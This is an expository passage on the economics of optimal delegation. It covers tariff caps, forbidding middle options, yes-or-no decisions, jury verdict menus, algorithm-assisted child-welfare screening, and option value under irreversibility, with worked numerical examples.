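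In their linear example, the state is the weight that the importing government puts on its own producers' profits relative to consumers' welfare. Suppose this weight is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 1.6. Their formula then gives a tariff cap of about 0.094, while a tariff of 0.167 would end trade altogether. Governments with a weight below 1.3 charge less than the cap, and the rest charge exactly the cap, so the model predicts that half of governments will set tariffs below their bound tariffs.

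The disagreement in this example shrinks as political pressure grows and vanishes at a weight of 1.75, where even the joint optimum is to stop trade. As the upper limit of the weight approaches that level, the best cap approaches the tariff that ends trade, and the agreement leaves every government free to set the tariff it wants. A cap helps only if the agent still wants too much in the high states where the cap would bind.

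Amador and Bagwell also consider governments that can compensate each other but lose some of the money in the transfer. The tariff cap is still optimal if enough is lost, but the governments can do better than a cap if payments are efficient enough.

### Restricting information instead of actions

A principal who controls what the agent learns can influence the decision by withholding information, while leaving the agent free to choose any action. Economists call the design of such disclosure rules the persuasion problem. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk prove that, under general assumptions, every delegation problem has an equivalent persuasion problem in which states and actions swap roles. The disclosure rules they consider either reveal the state or report only which interval contains it.

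Their proof uses a third problem that can be read as either delegation or persuasion. A buyer must accept or reject a product of unknown quality, and privately knows how high the quality must be to make it worth having. A seller offers a menu of tests, each of which shows whether the quality is above a certain cutoff. The buyer picks one test and accepts the product if it passes. This is delegation, because picking a cutoff from a menu is the same as picking an action from a delegation set. It is also persuasion, because the buyer would make the same purchases if the seller published the results of all the tests, which would reveal the interval between cutoffs that contains the quality. Removing a range of cutoffs from the menu corresponds to hiding the differences between the qualities in that range.

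The two problems have different payoffs, so a principal cannot simply replace banning actions with withholding information in the same situation. In an example from Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk, the state is uniform between 0 and 1 and the agent wants the action to equal it. If the principal reveals only whether the state is above 1/3, the agent chooses 1/6 or 2/3 and switches between them at 1/3. If the principal reveals the exact state but permits only 1/6 and 2/3, the agent switches at 5/12, the midpoint of the two actions.

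The equivalence is useful mainly because it lets economists solve delegation problems with methods developed for persuasion. Alonso and Matouschek, and later Amador and Bagwell, found conditions under which it is optimal to let the expert choose from a single interval. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk derive the same conditions under weaker technical assumptions, and also obtain new conditions for sets made of two separate intervals.

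## When should options in the middle be forbidden?

A cap works on a manager whose only fault is wanting too much. Other experts compromise too readily, either because they react too weakly to what they know or because a compromise spares them the work of gathering information. A gap in the delegation set removes the compromise and makes the expert choose between clearly different actions.

### An expert who responds too little

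Suppose the factory manager dislikes both shrinking the plant and expanding it. When headquarters' ideal budget is zero, the manager wants 3.33 million euros, and when it is 10 million, the manager wants 6.67 million. In between, the manager's preferred budget rises by only a third of a euro for each extra euro in headquarters' ideal budget. On the scale from 0 to 1, the manager wants 1/3 + s/3 in state s.

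Neither a floor nor a cap helps here, because a floor raises spending in weak markets, where the manager already spends too much, and a cap lowers it in strong markets, where the manager already spends too little. The best interval therefore lets the manager choose any budget, and headquarters loses 1/27 (about 0.037). If headquarters instead permits only 2.5 million and 7.5 million, the manager picks the larger sum whenever the right budget is above 5 million. The loss falls to 1/48 (about 0.021), compared with 0.083 for a fixed budget.

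Both permitted sums lie outside the range the manager would choose from if unrestricted, so the manager has to react more strongly than he or she would like. If headquarters also permitted 5 million, the manager would choose it whenever the right budget was between 1.25 and 8.75 million, and the loss would more than double, to 0.044.

*Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (Melumad and Shibano, 1991) solved this kind of problem for squared losses, equally likely states and ideal actions that are linear in the state. As Amador and colleagues restate the result, permitting just two actions is best if the principal's ideal action moves more than twice as fast as the expert's and the principal wants a lower action than the expert in the lowest state and a higher one in the highest. The factor of two comes from the function T that Alonso and Matouschek use to test for gaps. If the expert's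 ideal action rises by m for each unit of the state, the second derivative of T is 2m − 1. Filling a gap never hurts when T is convex, which requires m to be at least 1/2. In the example, m is 1/3, so T is not convex.

The expert may be worse off for having a choice. This manager's expected loss is 0.030 with the two-item menu but 0.009 with a fixed budget of 5 million, because 5 million is never far from what he or she wants. Melumad and Shibano found that, with enough disagreement, consulting the expert benefits the decision-maker and harms the expert. They suggest this may be why some parties try to avoid being consulted and why laws limit what decision-makers may ask.

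Headquarters does not even need to commit in this example. When the manager picks 7.5 million, headquarters infers that the right budget is between 5 and 10 million, and it would choose 7.5 million itself given that information.

### Mixing ranges and single actions

Amador and colleagues give conditions for sets that combine intervals with isolated actions. They call the resulting behaviour "escalators and stairs". As the state rises, the action either rises with the expert's ideal (an escalator) or stays constant and then jumps (a stair). At each jump the expert must like the lower and higher actions equally, so the expert's ideal lies between them.

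To use the theorem, an economist proposes a set of allowed actions and checks it. She builds a function of the state from the principal's marginal gain from a higher action and the probability of each state. This function, added to a multiple of the cumulative probability, must not fall as the state rises wherever the expert chooses freely, and it must stay within certain bounds wherever the action is constant. A set that passes is the best possible set. The theorem does not supply the set to check, and a set that fails may still be the best. The theorem's conditions reduce to Amador and Bagwell's for intervals and to Melumad and Shibano's for two actions.

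In one of their examples, the principal usually wants an extreme. In factory terms, suppose the manager's favourite sum is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 million. Headquarters wants to invest nothing when that favourite is below 3.75 million and the full 10 million when it is above 6.25 million, and the sum it wants rises steeply in between. Headquarters does best to forbid sums between about 0.73 million and about 9.27 million and permit the rest. Its loss is then 0.017, compared with 0.047 if the manager chooses freely.

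The edges of the gap follow the same rule as the best cap. In the states where the manager is stuck at 0.73 million, the right investment averages that amount. Headquarters also permits smaller sums, because forcing a manager who wants less up to 0.73 million would only move the budget further from zero.

Menus of this kind are common. Amador and colleagues take two examples from work by Saran: hospitals that let volunteers choose only from fixed shifts, and charities that suggest a few donation amounts.

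### An expert who must work to learn the state

Forbidding options in the middle can also help when the principal and the expert agree on what to do in every state. *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options* (Szalay, 2005) studies an expert who starts out ignorant and learns too little, because the expert does all the work of learning the state while the principal shares the benefit.

Szalay's simplest example has three states, with probabilities 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8, and a matching action for each. Each side loses nothing if the action matches the state, 4 if it is one step away and 16 if two steps away. An uninformed expert takes the middle action and expects to lose 3. Learning the state removes this loss, so the information is worth 3 to the expert.

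If the principal bans the middle action, an uninformed expert has to choose an extreme and expects to lose 7. An informed expert loses 4 in the middle state and nothing otherwise, which averages to 1. Information is now worth 6 to the expert, so the ban induces learning whenever the cost of learning is between 3 and 6. The ban makes information more valuable because an uninformed expert would always choose the middle action, while an informed one would choose it only in the middle state.

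If the principal has to compensate the expert for the extra trouble, the ban raises their combined payoff only when the cost is between 3 and 4. A principal who didn't have to compensate the expert at all would want the ban for any cost between 3 and 6, because it cuts the principal's expected loss from 3 to 1.

In Szalay's general model, the states form a continuous range, and the expert's effort e is the probability of learning the state. The best delegation set either allows every action or forbids only a symmetric band around the action that is best without information. The principal can reward learning the state only by letting an informed expert choose freely, so stronger incentives have to come from making failure to learn it worse. Banning extreme actions would make learning less useful without making failure any worse.

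Take the standard example with no bias. A narrow gap that extends a distance d on each side of 1/2 raises an uninformed expert's loss by d². It raises an informed expert's loss by only 2d³/3, which is negligible when d is small. The expert's gain from learning the state therefore rises by about d². If c(e) is the cost of effort, the probability of success rises by about d²/c″(e), and each unit of it is worth c′(e) to the principal, who has the same stake in the decision as the expert. The principal's cost is an extra loss of d² whenever the expert fails. A narrow gap is therefore worthwhile if

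c′(e)/c″(e) > 1 − e.

For a cost function that Szalay uses, k[(1 − e)log(1 − e) + e], this holds when the expert would learn the state more than 63 per cent of the time even without a gap. If the principal must also compensate the expert for the effort, the threshold rises to 86 per cent. So the gap suits experts who are already diligent, because with a lazy expert it would mostly lead to bad guesses.

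Forbidding options in the middle can bring only small gains. With k = 0.05, if headquarters does not compensate the manager for effort, the best gap runs from about 3.8 to 6.2 million euros. It raises the chance that the manager learns the state from 81 to nearly 86 per cent, but lowers headquarters' expected loss by only about 4 per cent. In Szalay's own calculation, where the principal does compensate the expert, the gap removes about 4.5 per cent of the possible actions if all states are equally likely, and about 17 per cent if the extreme states have 99 per cent of the probability. If the extreme states are likely enough, it removes every action except the two extremes.

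Szalay's leading application is the criminal court. A judge who finds the evidence inconclusive has to acquit, because there is no partial conviction, and so has more reason to study the case. Szalay also applies the idea to academic hiring, describing economics committees that can reject a candidate, hold a preliminary interview or invite the candidate to visit, and political science committees that can only reject or invite.

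These examples fit the theory but do not test it, because a two-verdict system may exist for other reasons. The theory also depends heavily on commitment to the ban. When the expert has searched and learned nothing, both sides would like to restore the middle option, and an expert who expects this has no extra reason to search. Szalay therefore limits the model to cases where the rule is hard to change, such as a law that nobody can rewrite for each trial.

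### Adding bias to the problem

Ball and Gao study an expert who is both biased and initially uninformed. When the bias is modest, the best set of permitted actions has an upper limit and a gap around the action the expert would choose if uninformed. In the standard example, this form is best for every cost of information as long as the bias b is at most 1/4.

Suppose b = 0.1. An uninformed manager expects 5 million to be right but wants 6 million. If headquarters forbids everything between 5 and 7 million, the manager likes those two sums equally, and Ball and Gao assume that the manager then picks the one headquarters prefers, 5 million. An uninformed headquarters would choose the same sum. Forbidding these middle options lowers headquarters' loss by 0.01 when the manager knows nothing and raises it by about 0.0007 when the manager knows the state.

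This gap would be worthwhile even if it had no effect on effort, as long as the manager is uninformed more than about 6 per cent of the time. Ball and Gao credit Semenov with a model of this kind, in which the expert knows the state with a fixed probability. It resembles the case of unevenly likely states because an expert who often knows nothing behaves like an informed expert for whom one middle state is very likely, so the probability drops sharply just above that state.

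The cap in Ball and Gao's solution is higher than the 9 million that headquarters would set for an informed manager with the same bias. Raising the cap slightly above 9 million barely lowers headquarters' payoff, but it gives the manager more reason to learn about strong markets.

With a larger bias, a cap below the uninformed manager's favourite sum already rules that sum out. The best set may then be a single interval, and it is one if extra incentives lose their effect on effort quickly enough. For some costs of information, the best set is an interval plus one isolated sum so high that even the manager finds it excessive in every state. The manager picks this sum only in very strong markets, where the capped budget would be even worse for him or her. Lowering the isolated sum would make learning more attractive, but the manager would then pick it too often.

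Ball and Gao also show that a principal can do better with a slightly biased expert than with an unbiased one. If the two agree, forbidding the action the expert would choose without information also forbids the principal's own uninformed favourite. A small difference in preferences lets the principal forbid the expert's favourite while keeping an action closer to its own. For squared losses and a symmetric distribution of states, some small bias helps whenever the inequality above holds for an unbiased expert. With Szalay's cost function, the most useful bias is never above about 0.045, or 450,000 euros in the factory example. Even the largest benefit reduces an expected loss of around 0.029 by only about 0.0007.

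All these models let the expert learn either everything or nothing. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, Deimen and Szalay (2019) let the expert investigate which action is best for the expert, which is best for the decision-maker, or some of both. An expert with full authority studies only which action is best for the expert. An expert who only advises knows that the decision-maker will discount self-serving reports, and so in some cases gathers information that is equally useful to both. In those cases, the decision-maker does better by taking advice than by delegating, which reverses the usual ranking.

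### Effort that changes the state

An agent's hidden effort may also affect the state itself. In *Delegation with Endogenous States*, Gerardi, Maestri and Monzón (2024) consider an agent who always observes the state and agrees with the principal about the best action in it. The only conflict is that the agent bears the burden of the effort that makes some states more likely.

A manager opening a new branch can bring in more customers through effort, and more customers call for more staff. Suppose that with effort e the right number of employees is equally likely to be anything from 100e to 100e + 100, that the loss is the square of the hiring error in hundreds of employees, and that effort costs e²/4. The best rule is a floor on hiring, which forces the manager to hire too many people in the weakest outcomes. Extra effort replaces these outcomes with strong ones, where the floor does not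 bind. If the manager hires d hundred employees too many in the weakest outcome, the marginal gain from effort is d². Setting this equal to the marginal cost, e/2, gives the floor. To induce an effort of 0.5, the company should require at least 100 employees, although the right number could be as low as 50. To induce an effort of 2, it has to fix the number at 300.

If effort makes low states more likely, the best rule is a ceiling. If effort brings the state closer to a desired middle value, as when careful recruitment produces a balanced team, the best rule has both a floor and a ceiling.

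Forbidding middle options can help when effort makes outcomes more extreme. Suppose a city official can adapt an old project of middling quality or work hard on a new one that may turn out much better or much worse. If the mayor forbids middling budgets, adapting the old project becomes unattractive because no permitted budget suits it. Gerardi and colleagues prove that such gaps are optimal only under additional conditions, since a gap that seems to induce the intended level of effort can sometimes make a different level more attractive to the agent.

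Inducing more effort does not always require giving the agent less freedom. In one example of a rising range, the principal should leave the agent some choice to induce low effort, none to induce intermediate effort, and some again to induce high effort. This happens because effort both raises and widens the range of states.

### When a gap does not help

For an expert who already knows the state and has a constant bias, a gap usually only wastes information. Ball and Gao, following earlier work by Kováč and others, write the principal's payoff in terms of the agent's. In the standard example, the principal's expected loss equals

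(agent's average loss) + b × (agent's loss in state 0) − b × (agent's loss in state 1) + b².

The principal therefore benefits from making the agent worse off only in the highest state, as a cap does. A gap in the middle makes the agent worse off in middle states without changing the agent's payoff in the highest state, so it raises the principal's loss.

The same formula rules out lotteries. Anything the principal offers in a lower state must be unattractive to the agent in the highest state, or the agent would choose it there too. The principal can do this by lowering the action or by making it random. Lowering the action deters the agent in the highest state more than randomizing does, for the same harm to the agent in the lower state.

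Kováč and Mylovanov (2009), in *Stochastic mechanisms in settings without monetary transfers*, prove the general result for squared losses and a regularity condition on the bias and the distribution of states. With a constant bias, the condition is the familiar limit of 1/b on how fast the density may fall, and it has to hold only where the agent chooses freely. Outside such conditions, lotteries can bring the principal arbitrarily close to the ideal outcome, as Kováč and Mylovanov (2006) show by example in the working paper of the same title.

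The case against gaps also depends on the states forming a continuous range. If the right budget can only be 2 or 8 million and the manager always wants 1 million more, headquarters should permit exactly those two sums. The manager then picks the right one every time, because when 2 million is right, the manager wants 3 million, which is closer to 2 than to 8. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) shows that the best sets of options for finitely many states differ in structure from Holmström's, but approach his as the number of states grows.

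## What changes when the decision is only yes or no?

Many decisions have only two options, such as whether to launch a product, approve a drug, or release an AI model. The principal can't set a cap in these cases, because forbidding either option leaves the expert with no choice. The principal can hand over the decision, keep it and ask for advice, or try to change how much evidence the expert wants before saying yes.

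### How much evidence each side wants

Suppose headquarters must accept or reject a new product that the factory manager has developed. A good product earns headquarters 1 million euros, a bad one loses 2 million, and rejection brings nothing. The manager shares these gains and losses but gets an extra benefit b from a good product. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) uses this model. Here b measures an extra gain, whereas before it measured the distance between two preferred actions.

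The manager doesn't know for certain whether the product is good, but sees a signal s between 0 and 1. In the version that Garfagnini and colleagues use most, the signal has density 2s if the product is good and 2(1 − s) if it is bad. When good and bad products are equally likely, every value of s is equally likely, and by Bayes' rule s is the manager's estimate of the probability that the product is good.

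Headquarters would want to accept a product if s × 1 is at least (1 − s) × 2, so its cutoff is 2/3, or 0.667. The manager's cutoff is 2/(3 + b), which is 0.571 at b = 0.5. The two disagree only about products with estimates between 0.571 and 0.667.

For other odds and signals, the rule is to accept when

f_G(s)/f_B(s) ≥ [(1 − p)/p] × (loss from a bad project)/(gain from a good one),

where p is the initial probability of a good project and f_G and f_B are the signal's densities for good and bad projects. Li and Suen (2009), in *Decision-making in Committees*, describe the same rule in terms of two errors: false acceptance of a bad project and false rejection of a good one. Only the product of the odds and the cost ratio matters, so an optimist and a person who worries less about false acceptance behave identically. Better evidence brings people with different cutoffs closer together. In Li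 and Suen's example with normally distributed signals, halving the variance of the evidence halves the distance between two people's cutoffs.

### What an eager or a cautious delegate costs

If the manager decides and accepts every product with an estimate above t, headquarters' expected payoff in millions of euros is

∫_t^1 [s − 2(1 − s)] ds = (1 − t)(3t − 1)/2.

This is 0.167 at headquarters' own cutoff and 0.153 at the eager manager's, a fall of about 8 per cent. The loss is small because headquarters is nearly indifferent about the products on which it and the manager disagree.

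A cautious delegate makes the opposite mistake. Suppose the manager has no extra gain but counts the loss from a bad product as 4 million, twice headquarters' loss. The manager's cutoff is then 4/5, and headquarters' payoff is 0.140.

| Who decides | Cutoff | Bad products accepted | Good products rejected | Headquarters' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager with headquarters' aims | 0.667 | 11% | 44% | 0.167 |
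| Eager manager (extra gain of 0.5) | 0.571 | 18% | 33% | 0.153 |
| Cautious manager (counts the loss as 4) | 0.800 | 4% | 64% | 0.140 |
| Headquarters, without advice | always rejects | 0% | 100% | 0 |

The cautious manager does more harm here only because that manager's cutoff is further from 0.667. A manager who counted the loss as 3.2 million would have a cutoff of 0.762 and cost headquarters as much as the eager one. Headquarters would probably notice the eager manager's mistakes sooner, though, because nobody sees how a rejected product would have done.

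### Why advice now matches delegation

Suppose instead that headquarters keeps the decision and the eager manager only recommends. When the manager says "accept", headquarters infers that the estimate is between 0.571 and 1. The average over that range is 0.786, which is above 0.667, so headquarters accepts. When the manager says "reject", the average is 0.286, so headquarters rejects, and in both cases it makes the same decision the manager would have made.

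With budgets, advice did worse than delegation because headquarters corrected for the manager's exaggeration by granting less, so the manager's reports had to be vague. When the decision is yes or no, headquarters cannot approve a smaller amount. It would refuse a product with an estimate of 0.6 if it could see that number, but the manager reports only "accept", so headquarters cannot tell this product from the excellent ones. The manager therefore has no reason to be vaguer than the decision requires. Finer reports would add nothing, since a manager who wants acceptance always sends whichever message makes it most likely.

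Garfagnini and colleagues prove that advice and delegation give the same outcome whenever the advice affects the decision, and that advice is better for headquarters otherwise. If the manager says "accept" for every estimate above a cutoff t, the average estimate behind that advice is (1 + t)/2. Headquarters follows the advice only if this average is at least 2/3, which requires a cutoff of at least 1/3 and so a bias b of at most 3. A manager with b = 5 would accept anything with an estimate above 0.25, and headquarters would lose 0.094 on average by delegating. Headquarters gets zero if it keeps the decision and ignores the advice. This manager would gain from a binding promise to use the cutoff of a manager with b = 3, because headquarters would then follow the advice.

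If a bad product loses L million instead of 2 million, the largest bias at which headquarters still follows the advice is (L + 1)/(L − 1). With a loss of 20 million, this limit is about 1.1, because headquarters needs to be 95 per cent sure and the manager's recommendations must therefore meet a much stricter standard. The limit never falls below 1, however large the loss, but this depends on the generous assumptions that the manager feels the full loss too and that some signals are almost conclusive. A later section covers unequal losses with many possible actions.

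An expert who leans towards what the principal would do anyway recommends against it only on strong evidence. Headquarters would reject the product without advice, so a cautious manager's "accept" is especially convincing, and no amount of caution makes the manager's advice worthless in this example. Even a manager who counts the loss as 20 million when it is really 2 million leaves headquarters with a payoff of 0.044, which is better than rejecting everything. If a bad product loses only half a million, headquarters would accept without advice. An eager manager's "reject" is then always worth following, but headquarters ignores a cautious manager who counts the loss as more than 2 million, four times its true size.

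### When the principal has evidence too

Headquarters may have its own market research. In another example from Garfagnini and colleagues, headquarters and the manager each privately see a signal of the same quality. Suppose the odds are even, the possible gain and loss are 1 million each, and the manager has b = 0.8. Headquarters' payoff is then 0.250 if it decides alone but only 0.230 if it always lets the manager decide, because its own research goes unused.

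Headquarters does better to delegate only when its own signal is inconclusive. In equilibrium, headquarters rejects the product when its signal is below 3/8, accepts when the signal is above 7/8, and delegates in between. Signals in that middle range are more common for good products, so being handed the decision is mildly good news about the product. The manager therefore accepts at an estimate of 1/4, but would otherwise require 0.357. Headquarters' payoff rises to 0.297.

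A simple recommendation to accept or reject gives the same 0.297, because headquarters follows it for the same range of its own signals. Advice becomes strictly better when the manager can express degrees of confidence. With three possible messages, the manager can report doubt about a product, and headquarters can then accept it only if its own signal is above about 0.84. Authority over a yes-or-no decision cannot be graded in this way. But the payoff rises only to about 0.300, whereas honestly pooling both signals would give 0.333.

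Headquarters can gain slightly more by committing to a rule that makes the manager stricter. Under the best rule with two messages, headquarters accepts whenever its own signal is above 0.75, rejects whenever it is below 0.29, and follows the manager's advice in between. The advice then affects the decision in less promising cases than before, so the manager requires an estimate of 0.339 instead of 0.25 to recommend acceptance. The payoff is 0.303, but headquarters sometimes has to act against its own reading of the evidence.

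### Which verdicts should a judge offer a jury?

A judge can influence the jury's standard of evidence by choosing which verdicts to allow. Anesi and Seidmann treat the judge as the principal, the jury as a biased expert and the permitted verdicts as the delegation set. Their jury is too keen to reach some verdict, and may settle on a lesser charge when the evidence for a serious one is unclear. Judges therefore instruct jurors to convict on a charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence. Jurors who suspect murder but are sure there was no manslaughter are not allowed to convict of manslaughter as a compromise.

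Removing lesser verdicts also makes a conviction more severe, so jurors should want stronger evidence before they convict. This became an issue after the 1967 Detroit riots, when Ronald August, a police officer, stood trial for killing a young man at the Algiers Motel. The prosecution and defence both objected when the judge allowed only two verdicts, innocent or guilty of first-degree murder, and the jury acquitted August.

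*Latitude and Severity of Sentencing Options, Race of the Victim* (Kaplan and Simon, 1972) describes an experiment by the psychologist Neil Vidmar based on the case. In it, 54 per cent of the simulated jurors acquitted when the only alternative was first-degree murder, compared with 8 per cent when they could also choose manslaughter or second-degree murder. Convictions for first-degree murder also fell, from 46 to 8 per cent, so a prosecutor who wants that conviction may prefer to leave out the intermediate verdicts.

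Kaplan and Simon then gave 307 students a story about a fatal traffic accident. Across all levels of evidence, 76 per cent acquitted if the only alternative was first-degree murder, 59 per cent if it was second-degree murder, and 49 per cent if it was manslaughter. With all the verdicts available, 44 per cent acquitted. Even with strong evidence against the driver, who was drunk and had run a red light, 9 of 21 students acquitted when the only alternative was first-degree murder, compared with 1 of 15 who could choose any of the verdicts. When the evidence was weak, nearly everyone acquitted whatever the options.

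These results fit a cutoff that rises with the harm of a wrongful conviction. They don't show which menu produces better verdicts, because the stories have no correct answer to check the lesser convictions against. The students also decided alone, and Kaplan and Simon told them the sentence for each offence but not its legal definition.

A court can also raise the standard by requiring more jurors to agree. Li and Suen give a reason to set it higher than jurors would choose after hearing the evidence. Each juror bears the effort of following the case but shares the benefit with everyone else, so jurors are less attentive than they should be. If they initially lean towards conviction, raising the standard slightly makes careful attention more valuable and barely worsens verdicts. Li and Suen suggest that this helps explain why criminal trials, with their larger juries, demand more proof than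 civil ones. The greater harm of a wrongful criminal conviction is a simpler explanation. Li and Suen also note that minimising the expected harm from errors would mean convicting on less evidence when a defendant belongs to a group with a higher crime rate, which violates ordinary ideas of justice.

Scotland has abolished "not proven", a second form of acquittal, and raised the majority needed to convict. Under the reforms in the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict*, which apply to new trials from 1 January 2026, a conviction needs at least two-thirds of the 15 jurors instead of a simple majority. In *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition* (2025), the Law Society of Scotland, the lawyers' professional body, repeated its worries about losing the third verdict. In delegation theory, two verdicts with the same legal effect count as a single action, so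 removing one matters only if jurors care about what an acquittal is called.

### When should an algorithm pass a case to a person?

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm scores reports of child maltreatment. Reports with high enough scores are automatically investigated, and a social worker decides the rest. In *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, Xu (2024) asks when it helps to leave decisions to the worker, who has private information but may want to investigate too rarely. Unlike headquarters' private research, the score is visible to the worker.

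Suppose the agency wants to investigate whenever the probability of maltreatment is above 30 per cent, while the worker, who has to do the work, wants to investigate only when it is above 50 per cent. Xu calls the range between the two cutoffs the disagreement interval. Suppose also that the worker's information about a family is correct 80 per cent of the time.

After a score of 40 per cent, the worker's final estimate is either 73 or 14 per cent. The agency would agree with the worker's decision in both cases, so it should delegate. After a score of 70 per cent, reassuring information lowers the worker's estimate to 37 per cent. The worker then drops a case that the agency would investigate, so the agency should investigate automatically. After a score of 10 per cent, the worker never investigates, and neither would the agency on the score alone. Xu proves that delegation is strictly better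 exactly when the worker's two possible final estimates lie on opposite sides of the disagreement interval. In this example, they do so for scores between 20 and 63 per cent.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) similarly concludes that handing over every decision to an AI system is rational only if its values almost perfectly match the person's, but that handing over particular kinds of problem can be rational even with moderate misalignment.

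A better-informed worker can make delegation worse. Suppose the agency loses 7 from a missed case and 3 from a needless investigation, which gives it its 30 per cent cutoff. After a score of 70 per cent, a worker whose information is right 60 per cent of the time always investigates, and the agency's expected loss is 0.90. At 80 per cent accuracy, the worker drops cases when the information is reassuring, and the expected loss rises to 1.16. At 90 per cent accuracy, reassuring information is strong enough that the agency would drop those cases too, and the expected loss falls to 0.58. Better information for the worker can therefore hurt an agency that must always delegate, but never one that is free to decide for itself.

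Xu therefore argues that requiring human involvement can worsen decisions, and treats the European Union's requirement of human oversight for high-risk AI systems as an example. This interprets the requirement more strictly than necessary, since a person can oversee a system without deciding every case.

The most accurate algorithm may not be the best one either. Suppose 30 per cent of reports are true, and the algorithm sorts them into two groups, with scores of 15 and 80 per cent. When the score is 15 per cent, even worrying information raises the worker's estimate to only 41 per cent, so the worker never investigates those reports. The average loss per report is 0.95, compared with 0.84 without the algorithm. If the designer moves a few high-risk reports into the lower group, so that its score rises to just over 20 per cent, the worker's own information can again change the decision, and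 the average loss falls to about 0.73.

Xu suggests that misaligned aims may explain why people assisted by algorithms often perform disappointingly. In one study of antidepressant choices, clinicians did worse than the algorithm alone, whether or not they had its help. Risk scores also barely changed judges' decisions about bail and sentencing. But people who misread or distrust a score could produce the same results, and Xu acknowledges that bias is hard to separate from private information in real data. If scores are deliberately blurred, workers who find out may stop trusting them.

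## What if a mistake is catastrophic or irreversible, or the odds are unknown?

The standard example assumes that doing too much is as bad as doing too little, that the principal knows how likely each state is, and that the principal will learn nothing more by waiting. Dropping these assumptions changes how much freedom the principal should give an expert, and sometimes which expert the principal should choose.

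### When one kind of error is worse

Suppose that building too large a factory could bankrupt the company, while building too small a one only loses some sales. Headquarters now loses k(a − s)² when the investment is too high and (a − s)² when it is too low, with k above 1. If the manager wants s + b, a cap of c gives an expected loss of

L(c) = kb²(c − b) + kb³/3 + (1 − c)³/3.

The first term covers the states in which the cap doesn't bind. In the second the cap binds but investment is still too high, and in the third it is too low. The derivative is kb² − (1 − c)², so the best cap is

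c = 1 − b√k.

A manager who always wants too little, s − b, needs a floor instead. The same steps give a best floor of b/√k. For b = 0.2, the results are:

| | Equal losses (k = 1) | Overshooting nine times as costly (k = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Best cap for the bold manager | 8 million | 4 million |
| Loss with that cap | 0.029 | 0.168 |
| Loss with no cap | 0.040 | 0.360 |
| Best floor for the cautious manager | 2 million | 0.67 million |
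| Loss with that floor | 0.029 | 0.033 |
| Loss with no floor | 0.040 | 0.040 |

Dangerous errors justify tighter limits on the bold manager and looser ones on the cautious manager. If headquarters kept the old floor of 2 million, it would lose 0.051, more than with no floor. Both managers disagree with headquarters by 2 million euros, but even under the best limits, headquarters loses about five times as much with the bold one. The ally principle must therefore account for the direction of a disagreement as well as its size.

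A bold manager's knowledge also stops being useful at a smaller bias. Once b reaches 1/(1 + √k), the cap binds in every state and headquarters fixes the sum at 1/(1 + √k). This happens at a bias of 5 million with equal losses and 2.5 million with k = 9.

These formulas are a worked illustration, not a published theorem. They give the best cap and the best floor, but they don't show whether a set with gaps would do better.

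Unequal losses can also create a bias where none existed. If the manager knows the state exactly, people with the same goal want the same sum, however much they fear overshooting. But suppose the manager knows only that the right sum lies in a range 4 million wide, with every point equally likely. Someone who treats both errors alike would pick the middle, while headquarters, with k = 9, would want a sum a quarter of the way up the range, which is 1 million lower.

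### When a mistake cannot be undone

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop or preserve natural land when development is permanent and its future costs are uncertain. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Both showed that delaying can be right even when developing at once looks worthwhile, because waiting leaves time to learn.

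The same reasoning applies to a product that a company cannot withdraw after launching it. Suppose the product earns 1 million euros in its first year. There is a 90 per cent chance that it is safe, in which case it earns another 5 million after that. If it is unsafe, it does 20 million of damage. Launching now is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 3.5 million on average, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if a year of testing would show whether the product is safe, waiting is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 million, because the company would then launch only a safe product. It would give up the first year's 1 million but avoid an expected loss of 2 million.

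Option value is the gain from choosing after learning the facts instead of before. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes it in a form equivalent to

E[max(X, Y)] − max(E[X], E[Y]),

where X and Y are the later payoffs with and without the project. In the example this is 4.5 − 2.5 = 2 million. It is never negative, since a person who learns the facts can always ignore them. It also doesn't depend on any dislike of risk.

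Waiting has this kind of value only if the launch is irreversible and the company can learn something in the meantime. If the company could withdraw an unsafe product after a year, launching at once would be worth 5.5 million and waiting would be a mistake. If testing would reveal nothing, waiting would only postpone the same gamble. Guidance from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also makes the opportunity to learn a condition for this value.

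Option value is a reason to give an expert more freedom to halt than to proceed. In the example, the chance to learn lowers the company's risk threshold for holding back, from 24 per cent to 5 per cent. If the expert halts a safe product, the company loses one year's earnings, or 1 million, and can still launch the next year. Launching an unsafe product costs it 19 million and is irreversible. Headquarters can therefore let even an overcautious expert halt a product, but require its own agreement for a launch.

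This argument has limits. The case for restricting launches rests on doubts about the expert's knowledge or aims, because an expert who already knows that the product is safe has nothing to learn by waiting. The argument also requires that halting be easy to reverse. Delay does permanent harm too if a competitor would take the market for good, or if patients would die while a medicine stayed in testing. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. An expert who halts the same product every year eventually destroys all its value, so headquarters needs some way to overrule the halt once the evidence is in.

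The theory is less settled when the principal chooses how much to invest, not just whether to invest. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) describe earlier work, beginning with Larry Epstein's in 1980, suggesting that in such cases the prospect of learning often does not favour the more flexible choice. They argue that it usually does favour that choice, and that the genuine exceptions are probably unimportant in practice.

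### When losses have no upper limit

The expected losses above are finite however large k is. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that some expected losses may be infinite. Data on how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases are limited, so people are uncertain even about how widely the possible outcomes are spread. The probability of extreme warming therefore falls only slowly as the warming gets worse. If the harm grows fast enough to outweigh that fall, the expected loss is infinite.

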